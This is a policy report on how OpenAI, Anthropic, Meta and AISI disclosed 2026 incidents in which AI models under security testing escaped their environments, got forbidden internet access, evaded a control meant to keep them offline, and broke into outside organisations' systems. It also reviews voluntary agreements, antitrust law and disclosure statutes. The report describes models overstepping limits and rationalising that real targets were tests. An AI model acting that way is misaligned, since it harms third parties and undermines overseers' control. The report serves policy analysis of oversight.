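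OpenAI wrote in its first post that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate, but the post left out that the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. On July 28 OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services, which it didn't name. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's update of seven bullet points.

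OpenAI published a full account on August 26, two days after Alabama announced its subpoena. It was far more candid. An internal team had seen models getting forbidden access to the internet in late May. Staff who followed up an alert on June 27 had traced it to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the company found that models had taken control of an internal system, repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, a day before the events that led to the breach. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded in its summary that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response. (In the technical report, published the same day, the word is "could".)

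Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs that the company began on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By July 24 it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The worst incident exposed several hundred rows of a company's data. The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. The environment should have been sealed off from the internet but was not.

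Anthropic told Irregular and two of the three organisations about the incidents on July 27, but could not reach the third at first. Neither of the two organisations had noticed anything. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and most of the transcripts, saying that publishing more could harm them. It also arranged for METR to review the incidents, and later tightened its rules for outside testers.

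Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. By August 31 it described them as both. It now believed the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. As with OpenAI, the first report reflected better on the company than the later one.

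OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents on August 4. Irregular had told it on July 29 about a break-in at a real website, which OpenAI did not name. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also told it on August 3 about 19 cases of models going beyond the limits of a test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved models from "another lab". Anthropic later wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in AISI's tests. AISI had detected the problem itself on July 28, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and took a week to publish. AISI is a public body with no shares to sell, yet it was no faster than the companies, which suggests that some of the delay is the time an investigation takes.

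Meta disclosed the least. On August 5 it confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service, and said it had learned of this from Irregular. The confirmation came after the news site The Information had reported the breach (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). Meta named neither the model nor the organisation (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*), and its statement did not date the incident or Irregular's warning. The Information's sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*).

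### Did one disclosure lead to the others?

Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's report. The incidents were up to three months old by then, so a cluster of accidents cannot fully explain why the reports clustered in July.

Irregular was a supplier to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic had known about the open internet connection before Anthropic's review. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in the same testing environment. Irregular also notified Meta, and told Reuters that Meta's case involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). OpenAI's announcement about one accident therefore probably helped it learn of another, through Anthropic and Irregular. AISI made its discovery separately,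 when its own security team noticed unusual data transfers three days into a test.

Meta probably also risked less by disclosing after other companies, since it could describe its breach as similar to theirs. OpenAI, which disclosed first, heard from 15 attorneys general, but its breach was also by far the most serious, so the comparison is rough.

Anthropic publicly encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Dye's model also suggests that each company that does so makes the others' silence more suspicious, because it becomes harder for them to claim that they have not looked.

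### Would it have come out anyway?

A more cynical reading is that developers disclosed only what outsiders already knew or would soon discover. The table shows who knew about each incident before the public did.

| Incident | Who noticed first | How long the developer knew before disclosure | Outsiders who already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 1 day | Hugging Face |
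| Claude models at three organisations | Anthropic | 6 days | Irregular and two of the organisations, because Anthropic told them |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | Irregular | 6 days | Irregular and the affected parties |
| OpenAI model in AISI's tests | AISI | 1 day | AISI, which published its own report |
| Meta model in Irregular's tests | Irregular | not stated | Irregular and The Information's sources |

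The reading fits four of the five cases. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement and held evidence pointing to OpenAI. Meta confirmed what the press had already published.

Anthropic is the exception. Its victims had noticed nothing, and the incidents might never have come to light without the review. No outsider is known to have been close to discovering them, yet Anthropic searched for them, found them and published within a week. Like every developer after July 21, it may have expected questions about its own tests, and Irregular might have found the fault eventually. There may also have been legal duties to warn the organisations. Even so, the case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes report what it could have hidden, at least when a competitor has just reported something worse.

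OpenAI also has a possible exception. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that on July 20 OpenAI described a separate incident, in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. Outsiders might have come across the post, so this case may not be an exception.

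### Incidents that stayed private

Undisclosed incidents leave little evidence, but two cases at OpenAI show that they happen. The first involves warning signs from May. By then, models had used other people's credentials to act on Hugging Face's site, and at around the same time an internal team had seen some of the forbidden internet access. The public learned of both only from the August 26 report, after a much larger breach had forced an investigation. OpenAI may not have understood earlier what the models had done, since it wrote that the leaders handling the response in July had not seen the significance of the activity.

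The other case is older and involved a human hacker. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, relaying a 2024 report in The New York Times, describes an intruder who got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. The company told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the forum held no customer data, and the breach became public more than a year later. The cynical reading predicts this silence when no outsider has been harmed enough to notice.

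Some incidents will stay private because nobody at the company has found them. Anthropic found six troubling runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If another developer had the same rate of troubling runs and reviewed 5,000 runs at random, it would have roughly a four in five chance of finding none, and could then honestly report that it had found no incidents.

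## How far have voluntary agreements among AI developers gone?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each decided for themselves what to disclose. All three had already signed agreements on sharing safety information, and they signed another safety agreement in September. The table compares the four main agreements.

| Agreement | Who signed | Who did not | Sharing of incidents | Penalty for breach |
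|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | A promise to work towards sharing information | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | xAI, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Confidential, among members, on three subjects | None announced |
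| EU code of practice, July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others; xAI in part | Meta, all Chinese developers | Reports of serious incidents to regulators | None in the code, but EU law allows fines |
| White House accord, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Nothing | None |

### Seoul and the EU code

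Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish, by February 2025, how they would decide that a model was too dangerous. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that limit, which each company set for itself. They did not specify what information they would share or by when. Of the four agreements, only this one has Chinese signatories.

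The EU's code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with a binding law, the AI Act. A developer that refuses has the same legal duties and must find another way to show compliance. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter covers incidents, so xAI evidently did not object to reporting them. However, the reports go to regulators, so a rival learns about an incident only if somebody passes the information on.

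### What the Forum's members tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the closest that rival developers have come to an incident disclosure regime of their own. Members can share information about weaknesses in models (such as a prompt that gets past the safeguards), threats (such as a group trying to steal a model), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (such as skill at hacking). The agreement probably covers a model's escape from a test, but probably not a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions.

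Members may use what they learn for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security, such as designing tests and fixing their own weaknesses. The list does not include working out how much a rival should pay into a pool for losses, so a loss-sharing regime would need new terms.

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum mentioned no minimum amount of sharing and no penalty for a member that doesn't share. It wrote that the first year had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but gave no figures or examples. It also hopes to bring in other frontier developers.

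The best-documented use of the Forum has an obvious commercial motive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to detect Chinese competitors that trained models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. American officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the country's AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit, and the companies also worry that the copies lack safeguards. This kind of sharing is easy to agree on because the copying hurts all the members, outsiders gain nothing from the reports, and a company that files one exposes somebody else's conduct.

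Reporting one's own failures is harder, and nothing public suggests that members shared news of the 2026 break-ins through the Forum. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's public announcement, and OpenAI learned of the incident in Irregular's tests from Irregular. Members may have warned each other in confidence. But in late May, OpenAI's staff had seen models getting forbidden internet access. If they had told Anthropic then, it could have started checking its own tests about two months earlier.

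A broader exchange has only been proposed. In August 2026, an Nvidia-led alliance of more than 120 organisations published plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The exchange would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, and no single vendor would control its findings. One security specialist quoted in the article expected near misses to be the most valuable part, because an AI agent's failed attempts to cross a boundary never make the news.

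Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to use the Trump administration's term for AI, is about how each company supervises itself. The signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

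The internal team and the auditor report to the company's own board committee. If an auditor finds a serious incident, the company doesn't have to tell the other five signatories, the government or the public. The accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, opens with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of sharing losses.

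Infosecurity Magazine reported that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each can choose its own. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this with an order Trump gave in June for a voluntary system in which the government would examine frontier models before release.

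On December 3 the White House announced a timetable. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by December 31, 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. Outsiders can use these dates to tell if a signatory is late, but there is no penalty for lateness.

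Much of the accord required little change from the signatories. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they already followed several of the practices and that such controls do not always work. OpenAI had a mechanism for keeping its models off the internet, but the models that broke into Hugging Face got around it.

### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

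In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023, including one to share information about risks with other companies and with governments. They turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and gave credit only for what companies had publicly disclosed.

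OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy rather than weak security, since a company may guard its weights well without saying how. But a rival deciding whether to rely on the promise couldn't tell the difference either.

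The Seoul commitments had mixed results too. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published the safety frameworks they had promised. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those 12 against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored only 52 percent. These scores measure the written frameworks, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

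No company did better than a C+ in the most recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. The index grades safety practices in general, so it is only indirect evidence of whether companies keep their promises. Nobody can yet score compliance with the White House accord, because its first deadline has not passed.

On the whole, the agreements that attracted many signatures required little, as the theory of self-enforcing treaties would predict. The Seoul commitments had the most varied membership and let each company set its own limits. xAI has stayed out of the Forum, where members exchange information, but signed an accord that requires no exchange. The main exception is the EU code, which requires more than the others but was signed by most leading Western developers, probably because the underlying law bound them whether or not they signed. Easy terms do not guarantee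 signatures, since Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord that xAI signed.

None of the four agreements commits a developer to pay any part of another's losses.

### What antitrust law allows

Developers sometimes blame antitrust law for how little they cooperate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal per se, which means illegal whatever the justification.

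Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and expects courts to uphold most safety cooperation. The risk comes from commercial information the reports may contain, such as planned prices, release dates or customer details, because competitors can use it to coordinate without a formal agreement.

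The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it can be to share safety information without disclosing commercially sensitive information. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 95 percent of the roughly 1,200 AI agents that escaped were running an internal OpenAI research model. A full private report on the breach could have revealed a good deal to rivals about a future product. A report on how the agents got out that omitted release plans and a general account of the model's abilities would be safer and almost as useful.

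Agreements to pause development carry much more legal risk. Suppose several developers agree to warn each other whenever a model fails a safety test, and to stop work on similar models until someone has found a fix. The warning alone would probably be lawful, but the promise to stop work looks like a restriction of output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the measures that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed.

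Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would endanger the public, and the Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

### Existing protection and requests for more

Companies have clearer protection when they share information about cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of an attack, or ways of defending against one, for cybersecurity purposes. The law has an expiry date, and Congress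 let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025. Much of what developers learned from the 2026 break-ins would fit the law's description, but a report that a model had deceived its testers without attacking any computer system probably would not.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research from antitrust liability. Courts must judge research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of a venture can limit any damages to the actual harm. A successful plaintiff normally gets three times that amount, so if customers had lost $100 million, the companies would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. Felstead thinks the law already covers joint testing and the exchange of technical benchmarks, but not pauses.

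More general guidance is missing. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew guidelines from 2000 on how competitors may work together. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing those guidelines, but they had published nothing new by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The old guidelines might not have helped much, because they presumed cooperation lawful mainly when the companies' combined market share was 20 percent or less.

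The Law Reform Institute drafted a bill in 2025 that would exempt developers who share information or assistance to prevent harm from frontier models. Felstead supports the idea. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, whose remark the headline refers to, suspects that large companies want to keep smaller ones out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies shared that suspicion.

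### Does the fear of antitrust keep developers apart?

Several current and former officials think developers can already cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation of this kind. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, promised to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to cooperate than the talk of a waiver suggests.

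For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about the harder question of a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that stifle competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, quoted the experts anonymously and did not say how many replied.

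Felstead agrees that courts would allow most cooperation, but argues that uncertainty is enough to deter it. A company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Guidance from the federal agencies would remove only part of that risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue regardless.

A lawsuit soon showed that this worry was realistic. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had agreed to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.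 They also cite against the defendants a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company need not wait for an exemption before acting on safety. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The lawsuit will probably make companies more careful about what they say in public, and perhaps about asking for permission. But it concerns an alleged slowdown, and the plaintiffs' theory would be much harder to apply to a report about a flaw in a model.

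Fear of antitrust law probably explains why developers have not signed a contract to pause. It explains less well why they tell each other so little about incidents, because they have accepted some legal risk when they expected to benefit. Six competitors have shared information through the Forum since 2025, under terms they designed with antitrust law in mind. Three of them exchanged data on distillation, where a lot of money is at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models in 2025.

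Developers could also have asked the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. In 2025 Felstead knew of no frontier developer that had asked, and suggested that companies might fear the department would decline to answer. Woodward's offer of a meeting has since made that fear a weaker reason not to ask.

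Developers can take some steps without an agreement. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators with that access might see incidents that a company would rather not disclose. Separate promises normally carry little antitrust risk, though the plaintiffs in the slowdown case argue that companies can form an illegal agreement entirely through public statements.

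Loss sharing would raise antitrust questions that incident reports do not. Members of a pool would need figures on each other's sales to divide a loss by revenue or use, and competitors should not exchange such figures directly. An independent administrator could collect the figures and tell each developer only what it owed. The pool would also need rules on whom to admit, and a small developer that it turned away might complain that its largest rivals had shut it out.

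## What do the disclosure laws require, and whom do they miss?

Three American states and the EU, through its AI Act, require frontier developers to make disclosures whether or not they have signed a voluntary agreement. California passed the first of the state laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

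The table compares the three state laws with the AI Act and its code of practice. The state terms come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text predates the version the governor signed, so some details may have changed.

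| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | The same four | A "serious incident" |
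| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The same as New York | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
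| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | The same | The same | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

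SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. New York's law had not yet taken effect (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026), and neither had Illinois's, which the governor signed on July 6 (Digital Policy Alert). The EU's duties already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce them (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

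A report to a state must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. California and New York also ask whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The EU code requires far more, including the chain of events, the harm, the people affected and an analysis of the root cause. Developers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). A regulator could learn something about prevention from a European report, but might learn little more from an American one than that something went wrong.

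### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, reads confidential files and injures nobody. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported incidents roughly like this in the summer of 2026. The next table compares this case with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Elements met | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury | None | Interference with the weights, and an injury |
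| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without meaningful human supervision | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, probably | An injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Getting around controls | Deception, probably; the increase in risk is open to argument |

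The billion-dollar threshold covers intangible property, so stolen data could count towards it, but a fall in the victim's share price could not. No incident reported in 2026 came close to that figure.

The fourth kind is the most likely to apply because it is the only one that requires no harm. A model that escapes through a software flaw has got around its developer's controls, but it hasn't obviously deceived anyone, as it would have if it had, say, falsified its logs to hide the escape. The exception for tests probably would not apply, because a hacking test elicits hacking rather than deception of the company running it. The last element, that the incident demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe, is a matter of judgement, and companies could reasonably disagree about whether a successful attack on a well-defended target meets it.

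The break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger California's AI law, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York and Illinois use the same four definitions, so it probably would not have triggered their laws either.

An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act used a broader definition, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls. The event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. A model that escaped its test environment and attacked a third party would very likely have qualified. The governor signed the amendment that replaced this definition on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), less than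 four months before the Hugging Face breach.

It is less clear whether the break-in meets the EU definition. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a serious incident directly or indirectly leads to one of four results. Two clearly did not occur here: death or serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The third is a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the break-in might qualify if the files held customers' personal details, but probably not if they held only source code. The fourth is serious harm to property or the environment, and it is debatable whether copying files amounts to that.

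The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further than the definition. It separately requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. The Hugging Face breach seems to fit this category well. But Meta has not signed the code, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the breach were running an unreleased research model, so OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't apply.

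### What OpenAI asked California to change

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. It limited these incidents to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

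SB 53 already applies in part to models that are still in training, although news coverage presented OpenAI's request as extending the law to them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model, and the state's reporting form must cover internal use. The break-in fell outside the law mainly because it caused too little harm. OpenAI's request would be useful because it would cover incidents even when no one is injured and require developers to look for such incidents.

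The headline about a law OpenAI "once fought" simplifies the company's earlier position. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent the governor a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Without naming SB 53, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, and it already had a federal agreement, so under his proposal it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

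Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not support the bill until the governor had signed it. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" the law, but this was true only of the period after it passed.

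That article, from September, also described a duty to notify victims. If a developer's models got past an organisation's security without authorisation and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to give the organisation prompt written notice. This would have mattered to the victims in Anthropic's tests that had noticed nothing, but it would not by itself inform rival developers. Lehane endorsed four other AI bills that California's legislature had just passed, but as he described them, none changed SB 53's definition of an incident.

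The chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could be a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he acknowledged that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had warned California in 2025 that young companies often can't absorb such costs.

### What a legal duty changes

A law that covers all eight developers in the earlier example takes away the option of staying outside and living off the others' reports. But the state laws only compel the reports and do not pass them on to competitors. California may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York and Illinois have similar lists, and other developers are on none of them. All a rival is sure to get is whatever it can learn from an anonymised annual summary. So each developer bears the cost of reporting,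 while the others benefit much less than the example assumed. (A state could use what it learns to issue a general warning, but nothing in the reporting rules requires it to.)

Secrecy makes reporting less risky for developers because journalists and plaintiffs cannot get the report with a public records request, but it doesn't protect developers from the government. In Illinois, the report goes straight to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties under the act. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice.

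A developer can no longer decline to join, but it still makes the first judgement about whether an event must be reported. If it decides that a model's escape involved no deception, it files nothing, and the state may never learn about the escape. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

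California's deadline also runs from the day a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company could claim it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. New York closes part of this gap by counting from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Even that rule doesn't help when a company isn't looking for incidents, as Anthropic wasn't until July. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to monitor outside sources, such as press reports and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents to them.

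Another provision of the state laws may cover some of what the definitions miss. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer that reassessed its risks after a break-in would have to summarise the result, even if the break-in did not count as an incident. These summaries are also confidential.

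### What has come out so far

By early December 2026, no state had published a summary of the incidents reported to it, and none was yet due. California is to begin producing them on January 1, 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois by 2029. California has a confidential channel for reports, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but outsiders can't tell how many reports it has received, if any. Even the summaries may reveal little, because the laws cover only a handful of companies and officials may have to leave out a lot to keep a single unusual incident anonymous.

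There is also no known enforcement action under any of the four laws. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August relied on consumer-protection and privacy law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53's first year, describes the law as a critical first step but concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

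### Who falls outside the thresholds

The laws use the computing power needed to train a model as a stand-in for its danger. Under a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed is six times the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion fragments, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of the American one. Its developer would have to report serious incidents to the EU but not to California, however capable the model turned out to be. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computing power, so unless legislators lower a fixed threshold, the models it misses become more capable each year. California requires its technology department to recommend updates annually, starting by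 January 2027.

The state laws also classify developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large ones. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue could train a very large model, lose control of it and not report it, without facing a fine under these provisions. New York defined large developers by computing costs until the March amendment switched to revenue, which narrowed the group, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich parent company from avoiding the penalties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

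The disclosure laws mostly miss companies that modify someone else's model. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power. A company that downloads a powerful open model may need only a tiny fraction of that amount to remove its safeguards.

The laws also don't require victims or outside testers to report incidents, even though they noticed most of the 2026 incidents first. All three states accept reports from the public, so a victim or a testing company could submit one. But officials must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public.

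Disclosure laws are harder to enforce against Chinese developers. New York's act applies to any sufficiently large model operating even partly in the state, which could include a Chinese model that a New York company has downloaded, but collecting a fine from a developer with no American assets would be difficult. In his 2025 letter, Lehane told California that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making that argument, though the enforcement problem is real.

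The laws also have smaller exceptions. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. The federal contract exception could become important as AI companies take on more military and intelligence work.

### When a federal standard can replace state reporting

All three states would let developers follow a federal standard instead. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. If it breaks that standard, it also breaks California law, so the state could penalize it for ignoring federal guidance that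 is voluntary everywhere else.

New York also requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them. California does not, so its officials could stop seeing reports from any company that chose to follow the federal standard instead. Illinois will accept only a federal standard that also requires equivalent independent audits.

Congress has so far passed no law that the states could designate. The White House accord of September 2026 would not qualify, because it does not require companies to report incidents to anyone.

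### Congress and the states in December 2026

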